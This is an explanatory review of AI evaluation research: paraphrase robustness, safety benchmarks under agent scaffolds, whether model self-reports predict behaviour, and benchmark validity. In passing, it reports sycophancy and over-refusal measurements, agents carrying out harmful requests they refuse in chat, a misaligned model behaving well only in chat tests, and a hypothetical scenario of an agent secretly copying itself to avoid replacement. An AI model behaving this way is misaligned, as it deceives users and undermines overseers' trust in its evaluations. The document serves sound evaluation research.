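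In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write free-form answers to questions from four benchmarks and to paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, one small Qwen model's result changed on 23% of the questions when its answer was taken by majority vote across wordings instead of from the original wording. Its overall accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out.

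Some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the scoring treated as separate results. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the same Qwen model's result changed on 22% of the questions although it answered only about 1% correctly, so nearly all of these changes must have been of this kind. Defective paraphrases may also explain part of the effect. On GSM8K, every model lost between 3 and 6.5 points on average across the wordings, and human annotators agreed with only 92–98% of the automatic checks they reviewed. The researchers report that a stricter check did not change their conclusions.

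These two studies' results are compatible. With suitable scoring, average accuracy and model rankings often hold when questions are rephrased, but the answer to any one question is less dependable.

The phrasing of the answer options can also affect scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four large open models in English and Spanish, scoring each option by the most probable of several paraphrases instead of by its original phrasing alone. This narrowed the score gap between the two languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC benchmarks and by 0.3 to 1.2 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The higher-scoring language typically lost points and the lower-scoring one gained them. Part of the gap therefore came from how well the options were phrased.

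### Two scaffolds that changed little on average

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested whether safety scores from direct prompting hold when a scaffold surrounds the model. It used six models as their providers served them in February 2026: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The four benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of sycophancy questions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Every model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

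- **ReAct** lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- **The multi-agent scaffold** has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- **Map-reduce** has the model split the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call (a worker), and has a final call (the reducer) combine the results.

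The study collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of those excluded were empty or came from the wrong version of Gemini. The table gives the change in the percentage of safe answers compared with direct prompting. The benchmark rows include only questions with a response in both set-ups, and the last row uses all the responses.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
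| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold performed equivalently to direct prompting on average. Before collecting the data, the author had decided to count a scaffold as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lay within 2 points of zero, and both scaffolds met this standard. This is stronger evidence of transfer than a failure to find a difference, which can mean that the sample was too small.

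The results for ReAct also held separately on three of the four benchmarks. Among the five models with data on every benchmark, only Mistral and DeepSeek changed places in the overall ranking. An evaluator who had tested these models directly could therefore have predicted their average scores under this version of ReAct quite well. This prediction was fairly easy, however, because the scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, and only about a quarter of the records contain one. The other responses came from a single call with extra instructions.

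The multi-agent average is less informative because it combines a loss on BBQ with a gain on TruthfulQA. Most of the loss on BBQ came from passages that contain the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic had instructions to look for biased answers, so the drop resembles the result with the bias-checking instructions.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Much of the loss appears to come from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions.

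A question might ask whether lightning can strike the same place twice and offer four possible answers. The model might split it into "What do people believe about lightning?" and "What determines where lightning strikes?" A separate worker answers each question without seeing the original options. The reducer then receives the workers' answers with the full original question and chooses an option. If a worker has described the popular belief, the reducer may choose the option that matches it.

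The author traced 150 map-reduce runs, not all of which involved multiple-choice questions, to see which steps received the answer options. Markers of answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step and 75 of the inputs to the reducer, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

The author then put the answer options back into every worker's prompt, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored, a recovery of 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, but Llama recovered none. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery. In another comparison on 200 questions, asking models to reason step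 by step with the options in place changed accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the original loss.

A separate experiment shows that the loss can't be explained by models being less safe without answer options. Five of the models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, producing 4,400 responses. The gaps below are calculated from unrounded scores.

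| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

MMLU measures knowledge, so we would expect scores to fall without answer options if the options help models recognise or guess answers. On the safety benchmarks, open-ended scores were higher. But every call in that experiment received the whole question, whereas in map-reduce each worker received a fragment, and the reducer still had to turn the workers' free answers into one of the original options.

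Half of the responses in the format experiment came from a scaffold that asked three workers the complete question and combined their answers. In the multiple-choice format, the scaffold and direct prompting each produced 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100. In the open-ended format, the scaffold produced 837 and direct prompting 843. Combining answers therefore had little effect on the total when each worker had the full question.

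The format also changed which model scored best. On multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion in 57.1% of its answers and Opus in 42.1%. On the open-ended versions, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Opus 75.0%.

### Opposite effects on the same questions

Map-reduce had almost no effect on sycophancy on average, but it changed the results of individual models substantially. Opus's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% with direct prompting to 32.2% under map-reduce. Llama's rate rose 18.8 points on the same questions, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the two models shrank from 38.0 points to 2.4.

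One possible explanation is how much the workers were told about the user. When the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions, 25.4% of the final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 39.7% when they did not. Opus mentioned these details on half of the questions and Llama on a quarter. The author looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions that lead a model to mention the user's politics may also be the ones where it tends to agree with the user anyway.

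These interactions affect whether a single safety score per model is useful. The study's generalizability coefficient of 0.251 applies to the models' average scores across scaffolds and benchmarks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879. If the coefficient were 0, average scores would not help predict which model is safer under other scaffolds and on other benchmarks, but at 0.879 they would be reliable enough for many practical comparisons.

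Because the analysis includes only five models, small changes to the data also change the estimate substantially. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to zero if the excluded responses are restored. These results do not justify using the average alone to approve or reject a model. They do not show that the average is worthless, and they are even weaker evidence about individual benchmarks. The largest source of variation was differences in how models ranked from one benchmark to another, which can occur even if each benchmark's ranking is stable across scaffolds.

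The study has other limits. In the format experiment, a program marked the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter, while a judge model marked the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect changes in both format and scorer. The author also built the testing pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, whose tendencies may have shaped the prompts or the rules for reading answers. Excluding Opus's results, the loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. The scaffolds were simple and lacked features such as document retrieval, so commercial systems may behave differently.

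### Rephrased alignment tests

There is less evidence on rewording in tests of how models tend to behave than in tests of what they know. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often models put a living subject first. One of its questions describes rain starting to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and asks which to deal with first. The study sampled four models four times on each of 262 paraphrased questions and found no statistically reliable shift from the results with the original wording.

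The researchers excluded any paraphrase that either of two judge models rejected, so the remaining ones were mild. They caution that the result does not rule out an effect from arbitrary rewording. Failing to detect a shift is also weaker evidence of no effect than passing an equivalence test, as ReAct did.

Informal tests of rephrased honesty, persuasion and sycophancy prompts have given noisier results. Rewording sometimes changed scores more than rerunning the same prompt did, most clearly for sycophancy, but the direction and size of the change differed between models and tests. Small samples make these results hard to interpret. Suppose a model is sycophantic in half of its replies to a prompt. If an evaluator collects 20 replies to the original and four to a reworded version, the standard error of the difference is about 27 percentage points, so even a 50-point change could be due to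 chance.

### Telling a changed behaviour from a changed measurement

When a score changes with the presentation, the evaluator should first read what the model received and what it wrote. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a 48-point gap between two commercial agent products on a set of factual questions. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter, so in replies that began "I can determine that..." it counted the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. In the same tests, models never chose "unknown" on BBQ because the software had left the answer options out of the prompt. Before this error was found, the result looked like severe bias.

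Scoring the same saved responses in two ways isolates the effect of the scorer. An apparent 14.2-point softening in how DeepSeek handled borderline requests became a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction when the author replaced a keyword-based refusal detector with a judge model.

If the format and the scorer change together, the evaluator needs a third measurement to separate their effects. Suppose a model scores 70% on multiple-choice questions marked by a program and 85% on open-ended versions marked by a judge model. If the judge also marks the multiple-choice responses and gives them 78%, eight of the 15 points come from the scorer and seven from the format, provided that the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of answer. Human markers can check its accuracy by marking a sample of each kind without seeing the judge's marks.

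The evaluator also has to check that both versions ask the same thing. Three of the 50 MMLU questions in the format experiment still referred to answer options that the open-ended version did not include. Without those three, the multiple-choice advantage under direct prompting fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

Unreadable answers need separate treatment because they can be a fault of the test or a real failure. Under map-reduce, the scoring program could not extract a choice from 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses. Opus's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks was 14.7 points lower than with direct prompting if these responses are counted as unsafe, and 10.7 points lower if they are excluded. A person might understand these responses, so the smaller figure is closer to what that person would experience. If another program has to act on the chosen letter, an unreadable answer is also a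 failure in use.

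## When what a model says about itself predicts what it does

The tests in the previous section mostly scored what models did. A *self-report* is a model's answers to questions about its own traits, intentions or behaviour. A questionnaire is much easier to run than a realistic behavioural test, but it is useful for forecasting only if the answers predict behaviour. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people's self-reports do.

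### Traits and situations in people

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that broad traits such as conscientiousness predict single acts poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the finding that correlations between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the behaviour.

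Seymour Epstein and others replied that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one question makes a poor exam. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.20 with each of many acts, and the acts are otherwise unrelated. The trait then correlates at 0.67 with the average of 20 acts and at 0.90 with the average of 100. Both sides can therefore be right. A trait score is a poor guide to whether a student will cheat on a particular test, but it may predict fairly well how often the student cheats over several years.

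Averaging also discards information. In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that people have stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". One child might become aggressive when other children tease her but stay calm when an adult tells her off, while another child does the reverse. Their average aggression could be identical, so a trait score would treat them alike, even though each child's behaviour would be predictable in either situation.

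For language models, such a pattern is a model-by-context interaction. Evaluators who rank models by their averages treat it as error, but if it repeats, it can improve a forecast for a particular context. The variation can also be desirable. A model should change its answer when a user points out a real arithmetic mistake but not when a user merely repeats a false claim, so a test that required the same response to both users would penalise good judgement.

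In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard personality inventory to four models and two agent frameworks, before and after describing one of 12 situations, such as being in a bar or having lost a job. Under neutral conditions the profiles were reproducible. In some locations, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score fell by about 2 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. When the same model ran inside the AutoGen framework, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. Divorce and job loss produced the largest shifts, along with measurable changes in the models' reasoning. The prompts told the models to take the situation into account, so the score shifts may reflect how a model plays a described person.

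### Broad traits and specific intentions

Earlier studies had found that models' personality scores did not predict their behaviour, but most of them used broad traits and put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues varied both features to find out which was responsible. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on four tasks:

- **Risk-taking:** the model plays a card game and decides how many cards to turn over, when each may bring a reward or a penalty.
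- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, sees an opposing opinion and answers again. The score is how often it switches.
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions, states its confidence, then reviews the answers and states its confidence again. The scores show how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how much the confidence changes.
- **Implicit bias:** the model takes a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly it links social groups with stereotyped attributes.

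One questionnaire measured the Big Five, the broad personality traits that most such studies use. Its items, such as whether the model sees itself as cautious, don't specify a situation. The other followed the Theory of Planned Behaviour, in which a person's attitude, sense of social pressure and sense of control shape an intention, which leads to the act. Its items name the act and the setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

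For each task, the researchers wrote two versions of the intention questionnaire based on opposite policies, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. They combined these with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, giving about 54 observations per model and task. The correlations are calculated within each model, so a positive one means that the model acted more in line with a policy in the set-ups where it endorsed that policy more strongly. It does not mean that models with better self-reports behave better than other models.

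When models answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, the specific self-reports correlated with behaviour at an average of +0.40 on the three tasks other than implicit bias. On the same tasks, the best Big Five traits reached only +0.06 to +0.07, and every confidence interval included zero. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The correlations for the specific self-reports also differed widely between models, averaging +0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet across all four tasks.

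### Priming and common causes

Within one conversation, a model's statement about itself may correlate with its behaviour because the statement influences the behaviour. Suppose a model writes that it intends to rely on its own judgement, and is then shown an opposing opinion. Every new token depends on the earlier text, so the statement can lead the model to stand firm even if it would otherwise have given way. Kocielnik and colleagues call this *priming*. They found that asking a model to evaluate a policy tends to move its answers or behaviour towards that policy, even without an instruction to follow it.

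The other possibility is a *common cause*, a property the model acquired in training that affects both its self-reports and its behaviour. In that case the two should still correlate when they are collected in separate conversations. The researchers therefore repeated the tasks in new conversations without the questionnaire, keeping the temperature, seed and system prompt the same.

The first two columns of figures below give the correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last two show how consistent each measure was between the shared and separate set-ups.

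| Task | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Self-report with itself | Behaviour with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models' stated intentions stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed once the questionnaire was gone, as would happen with priming. An evaluator who asked about sycophancy and then tested it in the same conversation would find a respectable correlation, but it would not be evidence of how the model behaves when a user starts a new conversation. Sycophancy might still have a stable level, because the result only compares behaviour after a questionnaire with behaviour without one. Behaviour might be consistent across conversations that have no questionnaire.

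Honesty kept most of its correlation, which suggests a common cause. If we treat the agreement figures as rough reliabilities, the highest correlation we could expect is about 0.60, so 0.53 is close to the maximum. Kocielnik and colleagues still call this case provisional, because the two honesty policies are not direct opposites and one of their checks could not be applied cleanly. For most models, the correlation also disappeared when all the tasks were pooled. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations, while Qwen3 235B's fell from +0.72 to −0.14.

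On implicit bias, stronger stated intentions to sort without bias were associated with more stereotyped responses, and the pattern was no weaker when the self-report and the task were in separate conversations. The self-reports could still help with a forecast if the forecaster knows the direction of the relationship in advance. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to express opposition to bias without removing the underlying associations. The pattern was strongest in the two Claude models, at −0.97 and −0.95, and weak or absent in three others.

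The scoring may explain part of this result. The researchers corrected the sign of the behaviour scores according to the policy. Suppose that this reverses the stereotype score for one of the two policies, and that a model scores 0.4 in every run. It endorses unbiased sorting at 5 out of 5 and fast, intuitive sorting at 2. Its corrected scores would be −0.4 for the first policy and +0.4 for the second, so endorsement and behaviour would correlate at −1, and the behaviour scores would also agree perfectly between conversations. The model would still be acting against the unbiased policy it endorsed, but its bias would not have increased with that endorsement.

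### Why personas steadied only the self-reports

Small changes in temperature or system prompt give a model little that can persist from one conversation to the next, so Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 character descriptions that differed in background, occupation and personality. Self-reports became more consistent across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but their link with behaviour did not recover. The correlation moved from −0.07 to +0.09 for sycophancy, with an interval that still included zero, and fell from +0.53 to +0.38 for honesty. No model that had lacked a link across conversations gained one.

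A likely reason is that a character description bears more directly on the questionnaire than on the task. A prompt that describes a stubborn retired judge almost settles whether she defers to other people, so the model gives much the same answer in every conversation. When the model faces a dilemma and an opposing opinion, its response also depends on the dilemma's content and on how training has shaped its reaction to disagreement, and the description may have comparatively little influence. The experiment did not examine the models' internal activity, so it can't confirm this.

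*Stable Personas* (2026) found that self-reports and observers' ratings also diverged within long conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of models with strongly expressed personas changed by an average of only +0.20 points. Observers' ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt presented the persona. Anyone who monitored these conversations by repeating the questionnaire would have missed the decline.

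### Questionnaires designed for people and for models

The weak results for broad traits could come from using human tests on something that is not human. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain the problem with a standard model of a questionnaire item:

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here *X*ᵢ is the answer to item *i*, αᵢ is a baseline, ξ is the trait, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Psychologists estimate the loadings from people's answers. If a model's answers depend on something else, the scoring rules still produce a number, but that number doesn't measure the trait.

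A model can get human-looking scores on a personality test while giving every question the same answer, so such scores are not evidence against this problem. These tests balance items such as "I am outgoing" with reverse-scored items such as "I am quiet". A model that strongly agrees with both gets 5 and 1, for an average of 3, which falls within the range of human averages on one such test (2.89 to 3.66).

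In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether a questionnaire about models' own behaviour would better predict what they do. Its 300 items covered habits such as refusing harmless requests, adding unrequested disclaimers and agreeing in order to please. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Contreras then grouped items whose answers rose and fell together, keeping 100 items in five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scores were highly reliable, and the same groups appeared in both halves of the data.

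The models wrote 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 to provide a measure of the models' behavior. The average correlation between a model's self-report and its human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Averaging more self-reports would hardly have raised the correlation, because each score already combined at least ten items and 30 runs. Noise in the ratings does not explain the low correlation either, since they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

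Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, but models' self-reports correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although with only 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words.

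Self-reports also depended on the form of the question. Direct statements and short scenarios about the same behaviours produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07, so there was no single self-report to compare with behaviour. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings, so a developer who validated the questionnaire with model judges alone might have trusted it. That gap comes from one test without correction for multiple comparisons, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

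The human tests that Jung and colleagues used were also internally coherent, even though they failed to predict the models' letters and advice. Models that scored high on the sexism test also tended to score high on the racism test (correlation 0.47), as theory predicts. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but give more racially skewed housing advice. One explanation is that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers safety training, while an ordinary request for a letter or housing advice does not.

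Even a model's questionnaire answers are not always stable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave more than two dozen models human personality questionnaires and versions adapted for AI. In the main experiment, they asked the questions in 250 orders at temperature zero, so sampling could not explain the variation. Answers to individual questions had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. In a separate experiment at a higher temperature, step-by-step reasoning usually increased the variation. Answers to the adapted questionnaires were no more stable than answers to the originals.

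This result and the high reliability that Contreras reports can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Tosato and colleagues measured how much each model's answers varied. They asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, so changing the order changed the text that preceded each question. Contreras used a new conversation for every item, averaged the answers, and measured whether the models kept their positions relative to one another. Models can keep the same ranking even when their individual answers vary. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but they measured only questionnaire answers, and the other studies in this section show that such answers can be only weakly related to behaviour.

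### Knowledge of AI assistants in general

A self-report may predict behaviour without containing information specific to that model. For example, a model could correctly predict that it will give way more often on law than on physics by using general knowledge about AI assistants. The useful measure is therefore *incremental validity*, which is how much the self-report improves a forecast beyond information that is already available or easier to get.

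Blandfort and Pawar tested how well 12 model set-ups predicted their own behaviour. When the models predicted from a bare description, the average correlation with their behaviour was +0.04. It rose to +0.19 when the researchers gave each model its measured rates under other conditions, and to +0.24 when they showed it the exact test items. Models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour about as well (+0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves did so better (+0.35). A model's predictions also matched other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

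A forecast that averaged other models' measured behaviour had a correlation of +0.53. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for that average, the remaining correlation was +0.04 for plain self-reports, with an interval that included zero, and +0.12 for predictions based on the exact items, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. This small gain need not reflect self-knowledge, because a model could also achieve it by using information in the test items that the other models' average did not capture.

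How much a self-report could add depends on the behaviour. On a capability test, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policy, the share was as high as 97%, so an accurate self-report could have added much more. But on the two policy tests, plain self-reports correlated with behaviour at only +0.01 and +0.08.

Naming the model did consistently make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' predictions about themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions about AI agents in general. An evaluator who can't measure a behaviour directly would therefore get a less biased answer by asking about AI agents in general, with no apparent loss of accuracy.

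More capable models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not show clearly better self-knowledge than smaller models. On four shared evaluations, their correlation for plain self-reports was 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four open models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour the training covered, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

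### Questionnaire answers and agents' actions

An agent is a language model inside a scaffold that lets it act, for example by running code or sending messages. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answers about hypothetical situations cannot stand in for what an agent does. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it has access to the company's files, then ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would have to notice one email about an update among lunch plans, safety policies and file listings. Nobody would tell it that copying itself was an option or that this was a moral choice.

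An agent's *inputs* differ from a questionnaire's, and so do its *outputs*, because the agent builds its own sequence of actions instead of choosing "yes" or "no". Each action may look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. The agent also *interacts* with its environment over many steps, so an early result or mistake can change what it does later. Its *internal processing* differs too, since the scaffold may prompt it to plan, store information and retrieve it later. Questionnaire answers would have to predict the agent's behavior despite all four differences, and also across the situations in which people use agents.

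Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite addresses this directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry out the same requests as agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training with human feedback to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence in the paper is weaker for this purpose. A model with access to tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. This shows that a scaffold can change what a model is able to do, but not that it changes which harmful actions the model is willing to take.

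A model's answers about itself can differ from its actions and still help predict them. Even if every model's answers understate how often it behaves a certain way, they can still rank the models correctly. Researchers have to measure both answers and actions to rule out this kind of prediction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is still empirical and that their evidence is preliminary.

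The near-zero correlations on the two policy tests in Blandfort and Pawar's study support their side. On a third agentic evaluation, in which an agent could act against the organisation using it, the correlation was +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where frontier models behaved almost identically under every condition of the agentic tests, because there was little variation to predict.

### The case for narrow self-reports

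Kocielnik and colleagues argue that an evaluator who knows which behaviour matters should ask the model about that behaviour, in that setting, and measure it in a separate conversation. When self-reports and behaviour were measured in the same conversation, questions about specific behaviours predicted what the model did far better than questions about broad traits. For honesty, most of that advantage remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. They also report that differences in self-reports between models correlate with differences in behaviour, so the answers could help someone choose between models.

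Contreras's average correlation of 0.09 across 25 models counts against that last use. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because Contreras asked about general habits and Kocielnik and colleagues asked about intentions in a particular task. It would help to ask many models task-specific questions and compare their answers with their behaviour in new conversations. The evidence that narrow self-reports predict behaviour across conversations comes mainly from one honesty task and fewer than half of the 11 models tested. None of the four tasks involved tools or a long conversation.

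A developer could still check whether such a self-report is useful in a specific case. Suppose a company runs one model under 200 system prompts and wants to know which of them make the model overconfident about medical questions. The company could ask the model under each prompt how confidently it would answer such questions, then use new conversations to measure how well its confidence matches its accuracy under 40 of the prompts. The answers would be useful if they improved on the forecast the company could make for those 40 from an earlier model or from asking the same question about AI agents in general. The company could then use the answers to decide which of the other 160 prompts to test first. If the 40 were a random sample, the result would be a reasonable guide to the remaining prompts, but the company would have to repeat the check for another model or another behaviour.

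## When benchmark scores carry over to other tasks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The score measures a model's actual behavior rather than its self-reports, but people still use it to predict performance on other tasks. An insurance company might choose the model with the highest score on a reasoning benchmark to handle claims, although the benchmark contains none. That choice makes sense only if whatever produced the high score also helps with claims.

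### Ways to earn a score without the skill

Suppose a model scores 85% on a physics benchmark every time someone runs it. The model may have memorised some of the answers because the questions were in its training data, a problem called *contamination*. If so, its score would fall on new questions of the same difficulty.

A model can also use a shortcut, a feature of the questions that happens to correlate with the right answer. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the second sentence in a benchmark usually follows from the first when they share most of their words, a model can score well just by comparing words. It would then wrongly conclude from "The lawyer thanked the judge" that the judge thanked the lawyer.

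A benchmark's questions can be sound and still not represent the wider task. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that scores on such problems would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers.

Finally, a score can reflect general ability instead of the skill the benchmark is named for. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one claims to measure. If the labels are right, benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do. Accuracy on BBQ, the bias benchmark described earlier, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than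 like the other bias benchmarks. According to the paper, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model.

In the wider results, safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks often agreed as closely with benchmarks that had a different label as with those that had the same one, so a "reasoning" score may add little information to a "knowledge" score. Two benchmarks may define safety differently and each measure its own definition well, so weak agreement doesn't prove that either is bad. But someone who reads only the label can't tell which definition the benchmark uses.

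Many benchmark developers do not check for these problems. Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and an argument that the tasks were realistic was enough to count. Fewer papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting (31.2%) or used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (16.0%). These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed moderately (0.52 after correcting for chance).

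### Commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. The study used four well-known benchmarks and a repaired version of each, with faulty questions filtered out or the text paraphrased. In WinoGrande, models identify what an ambiguous word refers to, and in HellaSwag, they choose the plausible continuation of a situation. Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects. The study tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

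The repairs mostly left the models in the same order, which can happen when the faulty questions favour the same models as the sound ones. Only WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, ranked the models differently, and it didn't predict better. Its ranking correlated at 0.35 with the ranking on a task about false beliefs, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande's. For the other three pairs, Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable evidence that the repaired version was a better predictor. Cleaning a benchmark may still be worthwhile because it makes the score easier to interpret.

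The benchmarks were little help in choosing a model for the other tasks. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 places if the 23 models had been ranked at random. On average, only about one of a benchmark's top three models was also in the top three on a given task.

Some of the remaining agreement could come from general ability, because larger models tend to do better on both the benchmark and the task. Gevers and Daelemans used *partial correlation* to remove this effect. They predicted each model's rank on the benchmark from its size, family and scores on three tests that don't target common sense, then did the same for its rank on the task. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of prediction errors. It is positive if, for example, models that rank higher than predicted on HellaSwag also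 tend to rank higher than predicted on the task.

No partial correlation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with 23 models and so many control variables, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

Gevers and Daelemans also tried to forecast the scores of unfamiliar models. They used *leave-one-family-out prediction*, which fits a statistical model to five of the six model families and predicts the scores of the sixth, and did this once for each family. They compared forecasts based on model size and the three control tests with forecasts that also used the commonsense scores. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than giving every model the average score, and negative for anything worse.

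The table shows whether the forecasts with commonsense scores had an R² above zero. *Macro-F1* is an alternative to accuracy that gives each answer category equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common answer.

| Task | Items | What the model has to work out | R² above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | about 192 | What a character wrongly believes | Yes, on both measures |
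| TRIP | about 100 | How a series of actions changes physical objects | Yes, on both measures |
| Presupposition | about 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | Yes, but lower |
| Implicature | about 121 | What a speaker implies | Macro-F1 only |
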